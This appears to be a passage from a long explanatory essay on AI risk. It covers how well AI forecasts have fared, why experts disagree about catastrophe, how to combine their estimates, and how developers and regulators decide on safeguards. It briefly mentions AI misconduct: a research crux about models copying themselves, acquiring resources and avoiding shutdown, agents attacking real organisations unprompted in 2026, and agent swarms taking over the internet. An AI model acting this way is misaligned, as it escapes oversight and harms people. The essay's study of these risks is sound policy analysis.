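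The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since made similar errors. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, but the test had only 15 problems, so that meant solving five. A reader pointed out that the advance looks smaller given that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, although none had solved more than one.

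In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that a model could complete 80 percent of the time. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd (2026), a writer on the panel, scored his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

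Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40 percent, against an actual 40.7) and too high for a software engineering test (88 percent, against an actual 80.9). Their largest error was on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI used in its risk models, where they predicted 62 percent and the best model scored 82.

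A few people expected faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described an extremely fast advance towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75 percent.

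Superforecasters usually start from how often or how quickly something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this method, which works well elsewhere, may fail for AI. It also reports the more forgiving view that AI abilities tend to rise together, so a dozen wrong forecasts about different benchmarks may amount to one mistake about the overall pace. On this view, forecasters who made that mistake won't necessarily repeat it.

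These results do not show whether domain experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. Experts were more accurate on AI in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but were less accurate there. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters have also become less cautious in predicting AI progress. By spring 2026, they expected models to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

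### The record on practical help

There is less evidence that experts overestimate how much AI helps in practice. The best support outside biology comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers predicted that the tools would cut their working time by 24 percent, and economists predicted 39 percent. The tools instead increased working time by 19 percent, though the developers still believed afterwards that the tools had cut it by 20 percent.

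That result may no longer hold. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 but considers the data unreliable because many developers now refuse to take part if they have to do some of the work without AI (METR, 2026). Losing them probably makes the tools look less useful than they are.

Forecasters may also overestimate the effects that experiments find in general. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared predictions with results for 66 research projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be larger. Those with expertise in the field were no more accurate, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. The errors about the laboratory trial fit this pattern closely, so they may reflect how people predict experiments as much as how they judge AI.

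Outside experiments, forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models more useful than the forecasters expected, but their spending is weak evidence of how much the models could help someone build a weapon.

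The same survey seems to include a direct counterexample on biology. The median forecaster gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI concludes that people underestimated how much models could help non-experts. However, a risk level is a company's judgment, based largely on capability evaluations, so the forecasters may just have underestimated test results again.

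Models also do less well at ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data from 2026 to estimate that models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths more than thirty times as long. This gap shows that people could greatly overestimate how much models help in practice if they judge by test scores alone. It cannot show that forecasts about METR's benchmark were wrong, because company research differs from METR's tasks and Naam's OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for faulty tasks and tools.

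### Why nobody can score the forecasts of harm

The forecasts of a deadly outbreak in 2028 will be almost impossible to score, even after the year ends. Forecasters who put the risk at 1 percent and at 0.005 percent both expect no outbreak, with 99 percent and 99.995 percent confidence respectively. If no outbreak happens, both will have been right, and the evidence will favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.01. Rejecting a constant yearly risk of 1 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance would take about 300 years without an outbreak.

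An outbreak would be far more informative because it would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 200. But the question includes laboratory accidents, so the outbreak might have nothing to do with AI, and investigators might never establish whether a model had helped. Successful precautions also make forecasts harder to score. If governments respond to a forecast of 1.5 percent by screening DNA orders and no epidemic follows, nobody can observe whether one would have occurred without the screening.

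Forecasters' accuracy on questions that already have answers has so far been little help in deciding whose estimates of the harm to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts) had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18 percent, not far below the whole panel's 0.3 percent. They also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01 to 0.725 percent.

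This is less surprising than it sounds, because the trial measured beginners' skill at a laboratory bench, while the chance of an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get the materials, and how far the disease spreads. A forecaster can predict the trial correctly without special insight into these other factors. But a wrong forecast can undermine the reasons behind an estimate of outbreak risk. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent because they expected a quarter of beginners to succeed with a 2025 model now needs to lower that estimate or find another reason for it. An estimate that was low because the forecaster didn't expect models to match expert virologists until the 2030s likewise needs to be raised or supported by another reason.

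The forecasters thought the trial was relevant but far from decisive. In the follow-up survey, they estimated the outbreak risk given different possible results from a repeat of the trial. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the beginners completed the core tasks, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. A tenfold rise in beginners' success would therefore raise the median estimate about fourfold, which is small compared with the 200-fold range in the panel's initial estimates.

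## Why do informed people still disagree?

Forecasters' estimates of a deadly outbreak moved closer together after they saw the results of a laboratory trial, but estimates of the largest harms have barely converged, even among people who spent weeks examining one another's reasons. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is fortunately little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, so experts often give their best guesses. The lack of evidence explains why the guesses vary, but not why some people consistently guess high and others low.

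### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, when GPT-4 was new, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million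 people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even this small change was not all due to the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger.

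Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. Opinions also varied widely within each group. By the end, the most worried sceptic gave an estimate of 2 percent, and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4 percent.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding by 2030, because years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing. Yet Rosenberg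 and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

Even important evidence may not bring people closer to agreement. In an invented example, a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25 percent and an unworried one puts it at 1 percent, but both see a 20 percent chance of some alarming discovery. The discovery would raise their estimates to 45 and 3 percent, and its absence would lower them to 20 and 0.5 percent. The gap between them would be 42 points with the discovery and 19.5 without it. Weighted by probability, these average 24 points, the same as the original gap. If the worried forecaster will remain more worried either way, the two can expect to converge only if they disagree about how likely the discovery is.

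The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about new lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which people often argue about in public, were weak cruxes for both groups. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 resembles the kind of demonstration the sceptics said would change their views, but there is no sign that anyone has asked them again.

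### Four positions

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the AI field is trying to build systems far smarter than any human without knowing how to do so safely. With current methods and understanding, he said, this "would go catastrophically wrong". The concerned participants in the 2023 study made a similar argument from history, that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents.

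Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of doom at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But he has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and people's adoption of those applications, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In their view, drastic measures against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They instead recommend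 resilience, a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it.

AI as Normal Technology's latest restatement of its position, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (autumn 2026), takes catastrophe more seriously than the word "normal" might suggest. It argues that governments badly underinvest in protection against pandemics and cascading cyberattacks, and that AI amplifies such existing risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that swarms of AI agents might become capable of taking over the internet, and the paper says this possibility at least deserves study. But it calls warnings of human extinction "sincere but simply wrong" and objects to treating AI's effect on biological risk as a problem for alignment to solve. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, disputes six earlier claims by AI as Normal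 Technology, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it, without aligning it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Naam, whose estimates of AI's success on company research tasks appear above, also fears concentrated power most. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His side's disagreement with MIRI matters a great deal for policy because the precautions conflict. Restricting advanced AI to a few closely watched developers might make loss of control less likely, but it would also concentrate power.

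In November 2026, two writers in the Breakthrough Journal argued that people who focus on the headline probabilities of extinction are focusing on the wrong outcome. The two have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. They accept that governments, criminals and others could do terrible damage with AI, but think debates about extinction distract from this. One of their examples is a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

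They also want less attention paid to misalignment and more to misuse, because they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. That evidence may be missing partly because few people outside testing are looking for it.

### Definitions and baselines

Some of the disagreement is about words. Axios notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scher told TVW that the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts sees about a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey question also covered disempowerment.

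The two groups in the 2023 study were much closer on some outcomes than on others. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1 percent, and the median member of the concerned group put it at 32 percent. That is a 32-fold difference, compared with a final difference of more than 160-fold for an existential catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Careful wording can prevent misunderstandings without new data, but it can't remove the whole disagreement, because both groups had the same detailed definition of an existential catastrophe.

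People also use different baselines. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of various sizes. The systems put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 percent, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent. If AI hastens a war that would have happened anyway, a forecaster's estimate of the harm from AI depends on whether they count every death or only the additional ones.

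Trials can establish some baselines, such as how well beginners do in a laboratory without AI. The baseline for a policy is harder to observe. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. President Trump objected that slowing down would let China catch up. Each is comparing a future with a slowdown to one without, and nobody will be able to observe both.

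### Barriers, speed and defences

People who agree about a model's test scores may still disagree about what would stop someone from using it to do harm. For biological weapons, much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge. Some sceptics in the 2023 study saw similar obstacles for AI itself, arguing that it would need physical as well as cognitive abilities and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. More trials and cyber tests should narrow the disagreement about particular weapons and attacks, but nobody can test whether an AI could kill everyone.

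The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But they gave very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how long it would take for AI's abilities to give it power over the world.

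*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), a later text written jointly by both sides of that debate, shows a similar pattern. Both sides agree that AI models will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028. They also agree that AI systems will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, unless a much stronger form of AI arrives first. This agreement is useful to anyone making policy for the next few years. But if both sides expect the same events until then, those events can't show which side is right about what comes afterwards.

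Part of the dispute about growth is conceptual. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence, and that any intelligent system can know only what it learns through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will exceed human intelligence in the same everyday sense. This answers the first objection well, but it does not show how far such a model could get without slow experiments, and that question may matter more for how soon it could become dangerous.

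People's trust in institutions also affects their estimates. In 2023, one of the main differences between the groups was how well they expected society to respond to dangers from advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, but their own evidence shows how hard it is to get governments to pay for it. They report that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation for pandemics since 2009, and that most of their recommendations were never carried out. A 2019 report had estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. This record supports their call for more spending, but it also gives pessimists a reason to doubt that governments will prepare for a less familiar danger. Evidence of how institutions behave grows each year, though a good response to small incidents may not show how they would handle a much larger one.

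### The weight of unlikely disasters

Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

One reason for this view is the expected number of deaths. At the sceptics' median estimate, a 0.12 percent chance of killing eight billion people, that number is 9.6 million, so someone who decides by expected value would still spend heavily on prevention. Critics object that this reasoning can justify almost any sacrifice to prevent extinction. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes this objection and adds that the severity of an outcome reveals little about its probability.

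Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such probabilities at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have no reference class (a set of similar past events) and no reliable theory from which to calculate the chance of extinction. They add that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to treating a figure such as 10 percent as a measurement, but a weaker one to taking precautions, because a probability that nobody can calculate may still be high.

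Even if more data made the probabilities less uncertain, people could still disagree about how much they should give up today to avoid an unlikely disaster, and about whether the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict AI or those who want to build it.

### Selection and self-interest

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey published in 2025, found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them. The 2023 sceptics' estimates stayed steady, which is some evidence that learning the arguments doesn't increase worry. However, most of those sceptics were superforecasters, and AI researchers might respond differently. A better test would give the arguments to a random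 half of a large group of AI researchers and compare how worried the two halves were a few months later.

The 2023 study also had selection problems. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, and staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the concerned ones. The study can therefore help explain why these groups disagree, but it can't show how common either view is. It also found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence, though simple deference may also play a part.

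Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to profit from the resulting rules. American developers face competition from cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that these models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' requests for a slowdown "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". The philosopher Carissa Véliz suspects that some people predict extinction partly as a marketing strategy, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

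Von Thun and Loke also both think the companies' fears are genuine, and there is other evidence for this. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, citing his age but also warning about the technology. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his shares in the company.

Commercial interests can also encourage people to play down the danger. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, became a leading opponent of a slowdown. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slower pace. A company's financial interest alone therefore does not predict what its leaders will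 say.

Critics also ask why executives who fear extinction keep building more powerful models. They may not believe their own warnings, or they may believe that rivals would carry on without them, so stopping alone would achieve little. Their conflict of interest is a good reason not to let developers write the rules or judge their own tests, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Independent tests could reduce the need to trust companies about what their current models can do, but not about what future models will do.

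### Facts, forecasts and values

*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare arguments that leading AI optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Like the 2023 study, it concluded that the two groups disagree mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. This is plausible, but public debates may understate differences in values, because participants can all agree that extinction would be terrible without saying what they would sacrifice to make it less likely.

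The disagreements about facts concern what current models can do, how much they help people in practice, and how well today's safeguards work. Researchers can settle many of these with better tests and fuller incident reports. The disagreements about forecasts concern how soon AI's abilities will give it power, whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and how well institutions will respond. Events may eventually settle some of these, but perhaps only after governments and developers have made the decisions that depended on the answers.

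People with different values disagree about how much present benefit to give up for safety, who should bear the burden, and how much concentration of power to accept in return for closer control of AI. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could disagree about all of these.

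## How can a safety decision be made while experts disagree?

Developers and governments have to make decisions about frontier models before anyone has settled how dangerous those models are. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this dilemma in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted while considering SB 53. Measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI abilities could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

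The second mistake is usually harder to undo. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can remove a safeguard that proves unnecessary, although its customers will have lost something in the meantime. Early rules can also do harm. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take. It feared that a detailed law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the most important risks, so it supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

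### Combining the estimates

Suppose a regulator will require extra safeguards for a model if the yearly chance of a disaster is above 0.2 percent. Three experts put the chance at 0.005, 0.3 and 1 percent, roughly the same spread as the laboratory trial's forecasters had for a deadly outbreak. Whether the regulator requires the safeguards depends on how it combines the three estimates.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Extra safeguards? |
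|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.005 + 0.3 + 1) ÷ 3 | 0.435% | Yes |
| Median | The middle estimate | 0.3% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.005 × 0.3 × 1 | About 0.11% | No |

The arithmetic mean is the right figure if the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. High estimates dominate it. If the most worried expert said 10 percent instead of 1, the mean would rise to about 3.4 percent, but if the least worried expert said 0.0005 percent instead of 0.005, the mean would hardly change. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so that second change would cut it by more than half, to about 0.05 percent. A single estimate of zero would make it zero, whatever the other estimates were. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

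A committee's voting rule has the same effect as one of these methods. If the three experts vote on whether the risk is above 0.2 percent, the majority says yes, because the median estimate is above 0.2 percent. If a release needs everyone's approval, the most worried expert decides.

For rare disasters, the arithmetic mean has the strongest justification, because a regulator that cannot tell which expert is right should not ignore the possibility that the worried one is. But it is easy to manipulate, since one expert out of three can push the mean above the limit by saying 0.6 percent, even if the other two say almost zero. The geometric mean can be manipulated in the other direction. If two experts say 1 percent, the third can bring it down to the limit by saying 0.008 percent. A regulator should therefore choose the method before it sees any estimates, and publish the individual estimates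 as well as the result. It could give more weight to experts with good forecasting records, but so far those records have been little help in deciding whose estimates of large harms to trust.

Sometimes the experts' disagreement does not affect the decision. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard would then be worth $25 million a year on the lowest estimate, $1.5 billion on the middle one and $5 billion on the highest. All three experts should support it if it costs $20 million a year, but if it costs $1 billion, only the expert with the lowest estimate should oppose it. A regulator can start with the measures that are worthwhile even on the lowest estimate, and debate the probabilities later, when considering more expensive ones.

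### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Developers rarely calculate a probability of disaster before releasing a model. Instead, OpenAI has several times treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it was not sure. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice, its threshold for that rating, but it added the corresponding safeguards. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same rating for cybersecurity as a precaution. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It confirmed the "Critical" rating on September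 1.

OpenAI's precautionary ratings reverse the usual burden of proof. Safeguards apply unless the company can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas normally somebody must first show that the model has it. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 reversed the burden in much the same way.

However, a precautionary rating need not delay a release for long. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the rating, and kept its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Outsiders with access can test whether the public version refuses dangerous requests, and one outside group, Irregular, published its own assessment of the model's abilities. But outsiders can't see whether OpenAI's internal controls worked. OpenAI also decides when its doubts are serious enough to justify a precautionary rating, and it won't have doubts about a danger that nobody has thought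 of.

### Dividing the question

Anthropic has one threshold for AI help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2), which could do more damage. In September 2026 the company found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Experts who disagree about whether a model is "dangerous" might still accept that finding, and the company can match its safeguards to the threshold the model has reached.

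Dividing the question makes the boundary between the two thresholds very important. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic seems to have put the burden of proof on showing danger, because strong but incomplete evidence left the model below the threshold. A company that asked whether it could *rule out* CB-2 might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same tests.

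Outsiders can read the test scores in Anthropic's system cards, but the company's assessors use their own judgment to reach a verdict from those scores. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. With its current access, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

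Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. An April 2026 update adds lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", to identify less extreme risks sooner. These give the company more warning, but only in the areas it has chosen to track.

### Safety cases

A safety case gives the developer a heavier burden of proof. The developer must argue in writing that a model is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a reviewer can reject the argument if it has a gap, without showing that the model is dangerous. OpenAI made a proposal for safety cases in September 2026.

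Safety cases for frontier models usually rely on one of three arguments, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI review (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument is becoming harder to make as models outscore experts on the tests that used to support it. OpenAI could not use it about Astra and cyberattacks because it had itself rated the model "Critical". The third is hard to make after the incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked real organisations without being told to. A safety decision therefore depends heavily on the second argument, and on how hard testers have tried to defeat the safeguards.

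As with a risk model, writing the argument down helps people who disagree find out why. One reviewer may doubt that the safeguards resist jailbreaks, while another trusts the safeguards but doubts that the company could detect that the model had been stolen. The probabilities also multiply as they do in a risk model, so a reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each of five independent steps should be only about 77 percent sure that all five hold.

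The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want them to succeed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that more careful work would have revealed the fire risk.

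An independent reviewer can correct for this only with access to the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which makes a similar argument. METR found that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey about the company's internal use of its models. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR during other work. The public can read Anthropic's conclusion and METR's opinion of it, but cannot check the evidence.

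### What companies have committed themselves to

Ratings, thresholds and safety cases all depend on what a company has promised to do with the result. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

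The scores measure only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The criteria also follow an ideal framework that one of the reviewers had helped propose, so another group might have set a different standard. But the reviewers gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

The review found few mechanisms for independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Outside experts would also have difficulty validating a company's risk models, because every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. An outside expert could check whether a company's estimate of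 a danger was reasonable, but would have no stated limit to compare it with.

Most companies also leave the most important decision to their own discretion, for example by writing that they "may consider" a pause. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it loosened this commitment in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

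There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if three companies are within two months of one another and all follow this rule, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous their models become. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

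Companies can still slow down by choice. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nobody outside the company could have required that delay, and the published policy gave no way to predict it.

Even a specific promise may not describe how a company makes its decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. He values the companies' risk reports, which have sometimes revealed embarrassing facts, but doubts that a law could specify such reports well enough to stop an unwilling company from evading the requirement.

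### Who should judge?

By the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed mainly about who should have the final say. In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Amodei's June essay had proposed something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) added a proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with long-term access to a company similar to an employee's.

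| Proposal | Who judges | Power over a release | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A private body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry | None at first; later, a model would have to pass before entering the US market | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities; signs of deception |
| Amodei's federal system | A government agency, or private testers that the government authorises | The government could block a release | Cyber, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three |
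| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists working inside the company | None | Whether the company follows its own safety practices; incidents; the alignment of models and of the training process |

The standards body would probably be the quickest to set up, because it would begin with companies voluntarily sharing models for up to 30 days before release. Relying on voluntary sharing is also its main weakness. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as saying that international standards bodies in banking worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Companies would also provide most of the body's funding, although its board would have an independent majority. A standards body might not prevent another suspension like that of Fable 5, since the government would keep its export-control powers.

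Congress would have to create a federal agency that could say no to a company. A senior White House adviser said before leaving in June that "there will not be an FDA for AI". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines such a law, which includes testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development.

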